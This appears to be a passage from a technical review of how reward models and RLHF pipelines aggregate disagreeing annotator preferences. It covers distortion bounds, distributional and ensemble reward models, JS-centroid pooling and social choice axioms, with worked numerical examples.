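When majority data outnumbered minority data by only 2 to 1, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. The proposed remedy is to learn a reward for each group and train the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. On one dataset, the resulting model beat the base model in 58 per cent of comparisons by one group's standards and 56 per cent by the other's. A model trained on a single reward from a 10 to 1 mixture beat the base model in 56 and 45 per cent, respectively.

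It is fairer to compare a single policy with the best that any single policy could do. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make this comparison in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, using average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach to the average utility of the policy the method produces. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and the log odds that they prefer x to y are s times the utility of x minus that of y. A higher s means that people more reliably choose the response they like better. The paper calls this number β, but it is not the KL weight. If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1 per cent of the time, s is ln 99, or about 4.6.

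Even unlimited votes can't prevent some distortion. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

which is 2.34 for s = 4.6. The reason is that votes understate strong preferences. Suppose response A is worth 1 to 19 per cent of people and nothing to the rest, while B is worth 0.1 to the rest and nothing to the 19 per cent. The first group votes for A 99 per cent of the time, and the second votes for B 61 per cent of the time, so the overall vote is even. A's average utility is nevertheless 0.19 and B's is 0.08. If there are many responses like B, a method that has only even votes to go on will rarely pick A. Pooling hard votes with the centroid doesn't help, because the centroid of an even split is 0.5.

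How much worse RLHF does depends on the setting. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference, its distortion is at most the square of the bound above, or 5.5 for s = 4.6, and it grows at least in proportion to s. With such a limit, Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can grow exponentially with s, and can even be unbounded if the two responses in each comparison are not chosen independently.

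In an example based on their proof, 96 per cent of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4 per cent value only B, at 1. In direct comparisons, A beats B 70 per cent of the time. Both usually lose to C, but B wins 4.9 per cent of its comparisons with C and A wins only 4.6 per cent, because the small group almost always votes for B. If nearly all the data are comparisons with C, B therefore gets a slightly higher score than A. This matters only when the policy can't choose C. If the reference almost never produces C and the limit keeps the policy close to the reference, the policy has to choose between A and B, and it chooses B, even though B's average utility is 0.04 and A's is 0.21.

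The example depends on comparison data that differ greatly from what the reference would write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference itself, as they often do in practice. They also show that Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no reward model, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the limit. The method trains a policy whose responses would not lose, on average, to any other policy's in a vote. Without a limit, that policy would choose A in the example with 13 and 7 annotators, because A beats both other responses, and would mix the three responses equally in the cycle.

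Shirali and colleagues argue for average utility as the goal for a single policy, based on what can be learned from votes. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores changes none of its votes. Yet it may change which group counts as worst off, and therefore which policy *MaxMin-RLHF* would choose. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, ranks responses the same way for all rewards that fit the votes. With equal weight for every person, that sum is the average reward. A developer can still maximize the worst-off group's reward, but must first decide what counts as zero for each group, which can't be determined from the votes.

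However, the usual methods don't maximize average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, also ranks responses by Borda count relative to the reference. In their example, three equally large groups judge summaries. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short ones, and the third values medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries win 50.3 per cent of votes against each of the others, so DPO ranks them first.

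No method can recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous votes alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this for people who always vote for the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of how rewards lead to votes, given at least two responses and two groups. The obstacle is again that different mixtures of annotators can produce the same vote shares. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) state in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures can do so.

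Annotator distributions would supply the missing information, but the logarithmic pool is a better way to combine them for this purpose than the centroid. It returns the average of the annotators' reward gaps if each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model. In the example where the vote between A and B was even, the logarithmic pool gives A a lead of 0.49, which is s times the difference in average utility. The centroid of the same distributions gives A a lead of 0.04, and the linear pool gives none. The logarithmic pool is therefore the better choice for a developer whose goal is average reward, if the stated probabilities are accurate and one unit of reward means the same for everyone.

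Hard votes can give the same result if one member of each group votes on every pair. Suppose three groups prefer A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. All three vote for A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and all three vote for B with probability 0.009. The ratio is 9, which is the product of the three groups' odds. The logarithm of this ratio is the sum of the groups' reward gaps, and dividing it by three gives the average gap. Shirali and colleagues turn this into a training loss that uses only unanimous comparisons, which would discard 91 per cent of the data in this example.

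Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups and Bradley–Terry preferences, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best one must ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference give them. In a test with simulated preferences about length, training a reward model on unanimous votes raised its agreement with the true average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. To use the disputed comparisons as well, they suggest learning a separate reward model for each group and averaging the rewards.

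## Reward models that keep disagreement

Some reward modeling methods preserve annotators' disagreement by producing more than one score for each response. They may predict a distribution of scores, train several complete reward functions, or learn a separate reward function for each person or group.

A developer can also use disagreement in training without preserving it in the reward model's output. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a language model for ten simulated votes on each training pair and turned them into a margin, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. A 7 to 3 split gives |7 − 5|/5 = 0.4. They subtracted the margin from the score gap inside the loss, which pushes scores further apart when the votes agree. On 150 test pairs, three annotators estimated how many people in ten would choose each response. For prompts with more than one acceptable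 answer, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. But the model still gives each response a single score, so a small gap between two scores could mean that people are divided or that they all share a weak preference.

### A spread of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their Borda count theorem, uses ordinary comparisons with no record of who voted. For each response, the reward model outputs a distribution over scores. In the mean-and-variance version this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the predicted vote is

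P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The categorical version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Its predicted vote is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution beats one from B's, with ties counting as half. Both versions minimize −ln P(winner over loser), as ordinary reward models do.

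On the loan question, suppose seven people score A at 1 and B at 0, and three do the reverse. The categorical model can give A the score 1 with probability 0.7 and B the score 1 with probability 0.3. A then wins with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and ties with probability 0.42. Counting each tie as half a win gives 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, which matches the vote. But the model draws the two scores independently, so it doesn't capture that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. The spread of scores also mixes disagreement between annotators with each annotator's own uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both as "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input.

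Their main experiment used a different hidden context, the question that annotators had been asked. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on the combined data without indicating which question each comparison answered. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt came with one safe response and one harmful response, and the jailbreak rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the harmful one higher.

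| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
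| Categorical, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious decision rule, which scores each response by its 1 per cent quantile, the value that 99 per cent of its score distribution exceeds. A harmful but helpful response gets high scores under one question and low scores under the other, so its quantile is low. Predicting a spread didn't help by itself, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one when scored by their means. The researchers compared scores on fixed pairs of responses and didn't train a chatbot with this rule.

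Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to calculate r², the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. A developer could notice the conflict from this drop even if nobody had recorded which question the annotators answered.

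The cautious rule is less suited to disputes between people. On the loan question, at least three people in ten give each response a score of 0, so both responses have a 1 per cent quantile of 0 and the rule can't choose. Its choice also depends on where each group's scale starts. In the Pell Grant example, the information is worth 10 units to the 20 per cent of users who are low-income students and −1 to the rest. If leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone, the quantiles are −1 for including it and 0 for omitting it, so the rule omits it. Subtracting 10 from both of the low-income students' scores changes the quantiles to −1 and −10, so the rule includes the information, although no student's preference has changed.

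### A crowd sorted into six categories

Instead of inferring the spread from comparisons, a developer can ask many people to judge each response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, sort judgements into six categories, each with a fixed reward:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Partly helpful | 0.5 | −1.5 |
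| Not helpful | −1 | −3 |

The Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM) learns to predict the share of people who would choose each of six categories, which is the linear pool of their answers. The training target is a running average that updates with each new judgement, so it can follow changing opinions.

DPRM trains with optimal transport, where the cost of moving probability between two categories is the difference between their rewards. Suppose 90 per cent of people find a response helpful and harmless, and 10 per cent find it partly helpful and harmless. If the model wrongly puts that 10 per cent on "not helpful, harmless", the loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If it puts them on "not helpful, harmful", the loss is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. Cross-entropy is the same for both mistakes. But "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1, so confusing them adds nothing to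 the loss, even though one describes a refusal and the other a successful jailbreak.

Li and colleagues had no real crowd data for the experiments, so they simulated a crowd by asking a commercial language model to estimate the public's judgements and to play characters such as a teacher or a teenager. In one of the final tests, however, human raters each picked the best of five models' responses. The model trained with DPRM won 29.7 per cent of the time, and the one trained with an ordinary reward model won 17.0 per cent. With cross-entropy instead of the transport loss, DPRM won only 17.8 per cent, so predicting a distribution was not enough to produce the gain.

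Before policy training, DPRM reduces its six probabilities to their average reward. A response that everyone finds partly helpful and harmless gets 0.5. So does one that three quarters of people find helpful and a quarter find unhelpful, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. The reward model's probabilities preserve this disagreement, but the policy trains only on the average and learns to give one answer.

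### Why comparisons don't determine the variance

In the mean-and-variance model, a 7 to 3 vote determines only the ratio of the difference between the means to √(σ_A² + σ_B²), which must be 0.524 because Φ(0.524) = 0.70. The difference is 0.74 if both standard deviations are 1 and 7.4 if both are 10, and the model predicts the same votes in either case.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* states that multiplying every mean and standard deviation across a dataset by the same positive number leaves all predicted votes unchanged, as does adding the same number to every mean. Collecting more comparisons can't determine either number, so a developer can't tell from a standard deviation of 3 whether people disagree a lot or a little.

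Neither change affects which response has the higher quantile, because a quantile is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The cautious rule needs the relative sizes of the standard deviations but not the absolute scale. Comparisons among many responses can in principle determine these relative sizes, but in the paper's experiments, models trained on comparisons alone separated means from standard deviations poorly. Their estimates of the two were strongly correlated.

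The proposed remedy is to judge each response against two fixed standards, or anchors. These could be the boundaries between "bad", "normal" and "good". If the boundaries are at scores t₁ and t₂, and shares q₁ and q₂ of judgements put the response above them, then

σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = t₁ + σz₁

where z₁ and z₂ are the values for which Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Put the boundaries at 0 and 1. If 84 per cent of judgements place a response above the lower boundary and 50 per cent above the upper one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69 per cent place it above the lower boundary, z₁ is 0.5, and the standard deviation rises to 2 while the mean stays at 1. There are two unknowns for each response, and the two anchors supply two equations.

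The researchers tested the method on four datasets with several votes per comparison. When trained on one of these datasets, HelpSteer3, an ordinary reward model chose the better response in 79.4 per cent of cases on RewardBench, a standard test. A mean-and-variance model without anchors reached 78.7 per cent, and the versions with anchors reached 79.9 to 83.8 per cent. On a second test, PPE-P, the ordinary model scored 60.9 per cent, the model without anchors 60.3 per cent, and the versions with anchors 61.4 to 63.0 per cent. Half of the anchor labels produced most of the gain.

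These anchor labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, not from the annotators. The models without anchors lacked this extra information about quality, which could explain part of the gain. The source of the labels also affects what the variance means. The identification proof assumes that anchor labels and votes reflect the same distribution of scores, but an AI judge's opinions of a response may not vary as people's opinions do. To measure disagreement among people, a developer should ask the annotators to grade each response as bad, normal or good.

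This method also produces a single answer. When the reward model selected the best of several responses, using lower quantiles led it to pick responses that a separate, stronger reward model scored higher. This result supports caution about uncertain scores, but it doesn't show that the selected responses were better for people who disagree.

### Several reward functions at once

An ensemble of reward functions can represent whole points of view because each function ranks all the responses, whereas a spread of scores describes each response separately. Halpern and colleagues train such ensembles on vote shares, without annotator identities or predefined groups.

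The reward functions in the ensemble have weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. How much higher each function scores A doesn't matter. On the loan question, ten equally weighted functions are calibrated if seven score A higher. Two functions are enough if the one that scores A higher has weight 0.7 and the other has 0.3.

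The ensemble can reproduce patterns that a single reward can't. In the earlier three-way cycle, a single reward gave A, B and C the same score. Three equally weighted reward functions, one for each group's ranking, match all three vote shares. No ensemble can match the centroid's targets for the cycle, because no mix of consistent rankings produces them. A developer who wants a calibrated ensemble should therefore train it on the linear pool.

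Calibration doesn't show which annotators disagreed. The loan and novel questions both split 7 to 3. An ensemble with weight 0.7 on a reward function that favours A on both questions and 0.3 on one that favours B on both is calibrated whether the same three people dissented each time or different people did. Pairwise splits also don't determine how many annotators put each response first in a larger set. With three responses, every pair splits evenly if half the annotators rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, and also if all six possible rankings are equally common. Nobody puts B first in the first case, but a third of the annotators do in the second.

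### How many reward functions are enough

Halpern and colleagues measure the error of an ensemble as the average squared difference between its shares and the annotators' shares. They prove that an error of at most ε needs only a number of functions proportional to 1/ε. A simplified version of the argument shows why. Imagine that every annotator has a reward function, and draw k of them at random with equal weights. On a pair where a share p of annotators prefer A, the expected squared error is

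p(1 − p)/k ≤ 1/(4k)

The average over all pairs has the same upper bound, and at least one possible draw must be as good as the expectation. With k = 25 the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the population.

The theorem shows that a small ensemble exists, but not how to find it. Nobody observes the annotators' reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

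They also prove that a developer can remove extreme reward functions with only a limited loss of calibration. They measure how extreme a function is by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator. Suppose the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, and an outlier is any function that disagrees more than 11 times as often as the best possible function. Outliers then have at most a tenth of the total weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most 0.01. A stricter cut-off could remove ordinary dissent. If every question split annotators 7 to 3 with the same dissenters, the majority's function would disagree with a random annotator 30 per cent of the time and the minority's 70 per cent, so a cut-off of twice the best rate would exclude the minority.

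In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the ensemble one function at a time. They fit the first to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining errors, adjusting all the weights after each addition. They trained up to eight functions on each of four datasets, three with human votes and one with model-based scores. The benchmark was an ideal single reward function that always matches the majority and is scored as if it predicted a unanimous vote. On a 7 to 3 question, its squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. Ensembles of two to four functions beat this benchmark on new prompts in all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at about six functions.

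The benchmark is weaker than it seems because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model also predicts a probability, and if it predicts 0.70, its error on that question is zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ensembles predict vote shares better than a single reward model trained on soft labels. The advantage of an ensemble is that each function can train its own policy with a consistent point of view. In a further test with 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, the functions ranked responses differently, although they were more alike on the summarization dataset.

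This approach requires a training run for each reward function and another for each policy, and the developer must then store and run all the policies. Halpern and colleagues write that the system can show an answer from each policy, combine the answers into one consensus statement, pick the policy that best fits a user's declared preference, or sample a policy according to the weights. They suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer for highly contested questions.

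### A reward for each person

If the developer keeps annotator identifiers, each reward function can represent an actual annotator. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this without training a separate model for each one. It learns a small set of shared reward functions, called bases, and gives each annotator a list of weights for combining them.

Suppose one basis measures how far a response leaves the decision to the user, and another how plainly it gives a verdict. Response A to the loan question scores (2, 0) and response B scores (0, 2). An annotator with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A a reward of 1.6 and B a reward of 0.4. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap of 1.2 means she prefers A with probability 0.77. An annotator with the weights reversed prefers B with the same probability. The pipeline produces a distribution for each annotator on every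 comparison, including new ones, and the centroid takes these distributions as input.

Freedman uses voting instead of averaging these distributions. For each request, a language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule selects the winner. The voting rule uses only the rankings, so doubling all of a juror's weights doesn't change the result. This avoids treating a person with few recorded answers as hesitant, but it also discards information about how strongly she feels.

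When opinions change, the developer recruits new annotators and estimates only their weights, keeping the bases fixed. Jurors can retire after ω periods. If public opinion moves by at most δ per period, the jurors' age adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury and the current population. A shorter term keeps the jury up to date but makes it smaller, so it represents the population less precisely.

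A demonstration used simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity as the bases. The estimated rewards ordered 86 to 91 per cent of response pairs in the same way as the annotators' true rewards. Freedman then drew juries of 30 to vote on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four rules:

- **plurality**, which counts first choices;
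- **instant runoff**, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices;
- **Borda**, which rewards high average rank;
- **Copeland**, which counts head-to-head victories.

Juries from a single century usually elected the same response under all four rules, in seven of nine cases. Juries from all three centuries did so on only one of the three questions. On the marriage question, plurality and instant runoff most often chose one response, while Borda and Copeland most often chose another. The voting rule therefore mattered more for the mixed juries, whose members disagreed more. These results illustrate the pipeline but don't validate it, because Freedman specified the moral concerns and the distributions of the annotators' weights by hand.

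The pipeline keeps each person's dissent until the final vote and lets an auditor trace it, but the user receives only the winning answer. With only two responses, all four rules reduce to majority voting. On the loan question, A wins and the three dissenters have no effect on the answer.

### Scoring a policy with JS divergence

APPA, short for Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment, comes closer to the centroid than any of these methods. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, train a policy to answer opinion-survey questions with a probability for each option. Each group, such as a country, has its own predicted answer distribution. A small model makes these predictions from examples of the group's survey answers, so the group doesn't have to share its raw data. For questions whose answers have no order, group g rewards the policy's distribution q with

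1 − JS(q, p_g)

where p_g is the group's predicted distribution. For ordered answers, Srewa and colleagues use a transport distance instead.

If the developer averages these rewards over the groups, the best policy is the groups' JS centroid, which has the smallest average JS divergence to them, although the paper doesn't mention this. Suppose seven countries are certain of A and three are certain of B. Ignoring the KL penalty, averaging trains the policy to give A a probability of 0.82 rather than 0.70. If the developer instead maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, the target is 0.50 however many countries are on each side.

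During training, APPA keeps a running average of each group's reward and gives more weight to groups with low averages. At the centroid, the majority's reward would be 0.93 and the minority's 0.56. If every question split this way, APPA's formula would give the three dissenting countries about 95 per cent of the weight between them, which would pull the policy back towards B. Once the rewards are nearly equal, APPA returns to a plain average.

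The table shows results on survey questions that Srewa and colleagues held out. Each cell gives the average reward over all groups, then the reward of the worst-off group.

| Policy | Plain average | Worst-off group only | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |

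APPA did best on both measures. But training on a plain average directly targets the highest average reward, so if training works well, the resulting policy shouldn't lose to APPA on that measure. The plain average's lower scores suggest that training stopped short of the centroid. The results may therefore depend more on which reward is easier to optimize than on which target is fairer. The paper's most prominent result, a gain of up to 28 per cent for the worst-off group, comes from a different task in which the policy ranks the options and JS divergence isn't used.

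The output is a single set of percentages for all groups, such as 65 per cent for one option and 35 per cent for another. That suits a system that describes public opinion, but a chatbot that advises someone about a loan would still have to turn the percentages into an answer.

### Choosing what the user receives

Even a perfect record of disagreement doesn't determine what the system should do with it. Suppose users who ask about loans are divided like the annotators, with 70 per cent certain they want A and 30 per cent certain they want B.

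| Decision rule | What users receive | Share who get the response they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Always A | 70% |
| Sample a reward function by weight | A 70% of the time | 58% |
| Do the best for the worse-served side | A half the time | 50% |
| Show both responses | A and B | 100%, but everyone reads both |
| Let each user choose an assistant | A or B | Up to 100% |
| Abstain | Neither | 0% |

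Sampling preserves the vote shares in the output, but it satisfies fewer people than always giving A. A user who wants A gets it 70 per cent of the time and one who wants B gets it 30 per cent of the time, so the average share of users who get what they want is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Always giving A would raise that share to 0.7, but users who want B would never get it. Sampling makes more sense for stories or images, where people may value variety across many requests, than for advice that someone asks for once.

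Letting the user choose satisfies the most people without making them read two answers, but the system has to learn what each user wants. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalization can reinforce biases and create echo chambers, which is partly why they prefer a small ensemble. Abstaining requires the system to recognize disputed requests in advance, and the disagreement detectors in *Diverging Preferences* would be unreliable for this. A refusal also doesn't help either side with the loan.

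### Using the centroid inside like-minded groups

A mixed design would use the centroid to pool annotators only within groups that share a view, and train a separate reward for each group. No published system appears to do this. It could separate real dissent from mistakes. If people who want blunt advice have their own group, a single vote for B among those who want careful advice is more likely to be a slip. For a group that votes 9 to 1, the centroid gives A a probability of 0.998, while the mean gives it 0.90. If the vote for B was careless, the centroid is closer to what the group thinks.

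The first difficulty is finding the groups. Demographic traits explained little of the variation in the harm ratings described earlier. If every age group splits 7 to 3 on the loan, each group's centroid is 0.82, and the design shrinks the minority's share in every group instead of once. Grouping people by their past answers should work better, but only if their disagreements are consistent. Two groups are enough if the same three people dissent on every question, but if different people dissent each time, the number of groups grows with the number of questions.

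Imperfect groups also distort the overall result. Suppose six of the ten annotators are in a group that votes 5 to 1 for A, and the other four split evenly. The group centroids are 0.97 and 0.50, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.78. The same calculation with group means gives 0.70, the true vote share. A developer could check each group's residual before pooling. For hard votes, the residual is 0.07 at 9 to 1 and 0.18 at 7 to 3. A high residual would be a reason to divide the group further or to keep its members' rewards separate.

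If the groups really are like-minded and the annotators state their probabilities, the centroid almost equals the mean. The two differ substantially only with hard votes, and there the centroid is better only if the stray votes are mistakes. A group whose members would all choose A nine times in ten would also tend to vote 9 to 1, and for that group the mean of 0.9 is right and the centroid of 0.998 is far too high. The mean is therefore the safer default within a group, unless repeated questions show that the stray votes are errors.

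Most of the benefit of the mixed design comes from keeping the groups apart, which requires an assistant that can answer different people differently. If it must give everyone the same answer, the developer has to combine the groups again. On the loan question, perfect grouping gives one group a target of (1, 0) and the other a target of (0, 1). Weighting these targets by group size gives (0.7, 0.3), the linear pool of the original ten votes.

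## When a pooled target is a defensible consensus

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer needs one target for each pair of responses, and its developer may want to call that target a consensus. The best case for the JS centroid is that it treats annotators alike, matches their shared preference when they are unanimous, works with hard votes, and limits the influence of careless or hostile raters. The linear pool shares the first three properties, so the case for preferring the centroid depends on the fourth.

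### How far one bad vote moves the target

The JS divergence is at most ln 2, which limits how much an annotator's disagreement can add to the objective, but not how far she can move the centroid. The table shows what happens when one of ten annotators carelessly votes for B instead of A.

| Votes before and after | Mean | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0, then 9 to 1 | 1 to 0.90 | 1 to 0.998 |
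| 9 to 1, then 8 to 2 | 0.90 to 0.80 | 0.998 to 0.941 |
| 8 to 2, then 7 to 3 | 0.80 to 0.70 | 0.941 to 0.817 |
| 7 to 3, then 6 to 4 | 0.70 to 0.60 | 0.817 to 0.663 |
| 6 to 4, then 5 to 5 | 0.60 to 0.50 | 0.663 to 0.50 |

The centroid moves less than the mean in the first two rows and more in the other three, so a hostile rater on a closely divided panel has more influence under the centroid. In the second row, the score gap still falls by more under the centroid (3.5) than under the mean (0.8), although the centroid itself moves less. The centroid limits a rater's influence most when she alone dissents, and whether that is desirable depends on why she dissents.

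### Three reasons to dissent

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) separates errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation, which arises because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure or people really disagree. In each of the following cases, nine annotators vote for A and one votes for B, with a mean of 0.90 and a centroid of 0.998.

A pooled target can be defensible when the dissenter is mistaken about a fact. Suppose the two responses give different doses of a medicine, and the dissenter has misread a decimal point. Discounting her vote is right. If she were instead the only pharmacist on the panel, discounting her vote would be a serious error, but the centroid would discount it just as much.

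Even without experts, an answer's vote share is a poor estimate of the probability that it is correct. If A and B start out equally likely and each annotator is independently right 60 per cent of the time, every vote in A's lead multiplies the odds on A by 1.5. The probability that A is correct is then 0.69 after a vote of 6 to 4 and 0.9997 after a vote of 60 to 40, but the centroid is 0.66 in both cases. A developer who believes there is one true answer would do better to estimate how reliable the annotators are.

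In one of Plank's examples, someone is asked whether everything is OK and replies, "I'm just mad at my agent". Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether this person is all right. Response A says yes and response B says no. The annotator who picks B has read the reply in a way its words allow, yet training on the centroid teaches the reward model to treat her reading as almost impossible. A better response would mention both readings. The developer should add one, or clarify the request, instead of looking for a better way to pool votes on two unsatisfactory answers.

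Coyne asks whether it is offensive for a chatbot to reproduce offensive words from popular music. Suppose response A quotes a lyric in full, response B leaves out a slur, and the dissenter is the only annotator whom the slur insults. Her vote reflects a difference in values, not a mistake, and clearer wording wouldn't change it. Her answer gets 10% of the target under the mean but only about 0.2% under the centroid. If the same people object to every slur, their preference will have almost no weight in any of the centroid targets.

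The votes are identical in all three cases, so the developer needs other evidence. The developer can give the dissenter one new piece of information and ask her again. Showing her the correct dose should change a mistaken vote, and telling her which reading the user meant should change a vote that came from ambiguity. Neither should change a vote based on values. Repeating the question unchanged can catch slips, but it can't distinguish a firm misreading from a firm conviction, because both produce the same vote again. Answers to related questions also help, because a slip is unlikely to recur, whereas the same people should object to slurs each time.

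Some cases will still mix error with preference, as when someone objects to a response because she has a false belief about its effects. Plank recommends recording annotators' reasons, how unsure they were and how long they took, but still considers separating errors from signal an open problem. Developers can't assume that most dissent is error. Plank cites a study of language data that found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of the items.

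### Three meanings of consensus

People use "consensus" to mean at least three things: the position nearest to everyone, a position that fairly reflects the share of people holding each view, and a result that nobody has strong reason to reject. "Nearest to everyone" can mean nearest on average or nearest to the person furthest away.

| Meaning | Rule that serves it | Target for A after a 9 to 1 vote |
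|---|---|---|
| Nearest on average, by JS divergence | JS centroid | 0.998 |
| Nearest to the most distant annotator | Smallest maximum divergence | 0.50 |
| Fair reflection of shares | Linear pool | 0.90 |
| Nobody has strong reason to reject it | None that uses only votes | None |

Koliander and colleagues write that distance-based pooling usually aims for a result "as close as possible to all" the inputs at once. The centroid achieves this only on average. After a 9 to 1 vote, the dissenter's JS divergence from the centroid is 0.686, or 99 per cent of the maximum. A target of 0.50 would have a divergence of 0.216 from everyone, but it would not depend on how many people are on each side.

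The linear pool is the natural choice when the target should fairly reflect the share of people who hold each opinion. Coyne argues that percentages suit questions about community standards because the spread of opinion is what the developer wants to estimate. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, write that fairness may be a reason not to always give the same answer to a controversial question, since any one answer leaves out some considerations. They suggest varying the answer at random or listing a few typical ones.

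The third meaning is the most demanding. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that the Borda count favours a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to. Critics reply that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The centroid weakens this tendency to compromise. In the earlier example with 13 and seven annotators, the linear pool's top response was B, which nobody ranked last, while the centroid's was A, which seven people ranked last.

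Votes also don't show how strongly anyone objects. In the survey's example, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but the first has a higher product of utilities because it treats people more evenly. One comparison from each person isn't enough to identify the response with the highest product, but two are enough under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

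A strong objection is not necessarily a good reason. The logarithmic pool lets anyone veto an answer by assigning it zero probability, whatever their motive. *Position* (2026) discusses a proposal that everyone affected by an AI system should negotiate its standards, and objects that negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. Sometimes no single response will be acceptable to everyone. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that splits up to eat at different restaurants, and suggest that separate AI systems may sometimes be better than one compromise, but they note that a government may need one system for all its citizens.

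### What social choice theory says about the centroid

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of collective decisions such as voting. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who train on conflicting feedback should use this theory to choose their aggregation rule. They expect this to produce fairer systems that answer factual questions more accurately and are more widely accepted.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, question the statistical defence of ordinary reward training, which treats preferences as noisy estimates of one truth. Where people have legitimate differences in values, they propose judging a reward model by axioms instead. Two are central to their paper:

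- **Pareto optimality**: if everyone prefers A to B, A must score higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency**: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores must follow that ranking.

The second axiom provides the best social-choice argument for the centroid. Suppose a majority ranks the responses A, B, C and everyone else ranks them B, C, A. The majority preference on each pair then matches the ranking A, B, C. If the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair, the linear pool puts A first only when the majority exceeds 66.7 per cent of the panel. The centroid puts A first above 60.2 per cent, because it moves the targets part of the way from vote shares to majority verdicts.

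Adding a near-copy of one response can erase this advantage. With 65 per cent support for A, the centroid gives A an average target of 0.742 and B an average of 0.629. If a near-copy of C is added to the comparisons, B beats it unanimously, which raises B's average to 0.753 and puts B ahead of A, although nobody's preferences have changed. Conitzer and colleagues warn that near-copies may be common among chatbot responses and that the Borda count handles them badly, and pooling with the centroid doesn't fix this problem.

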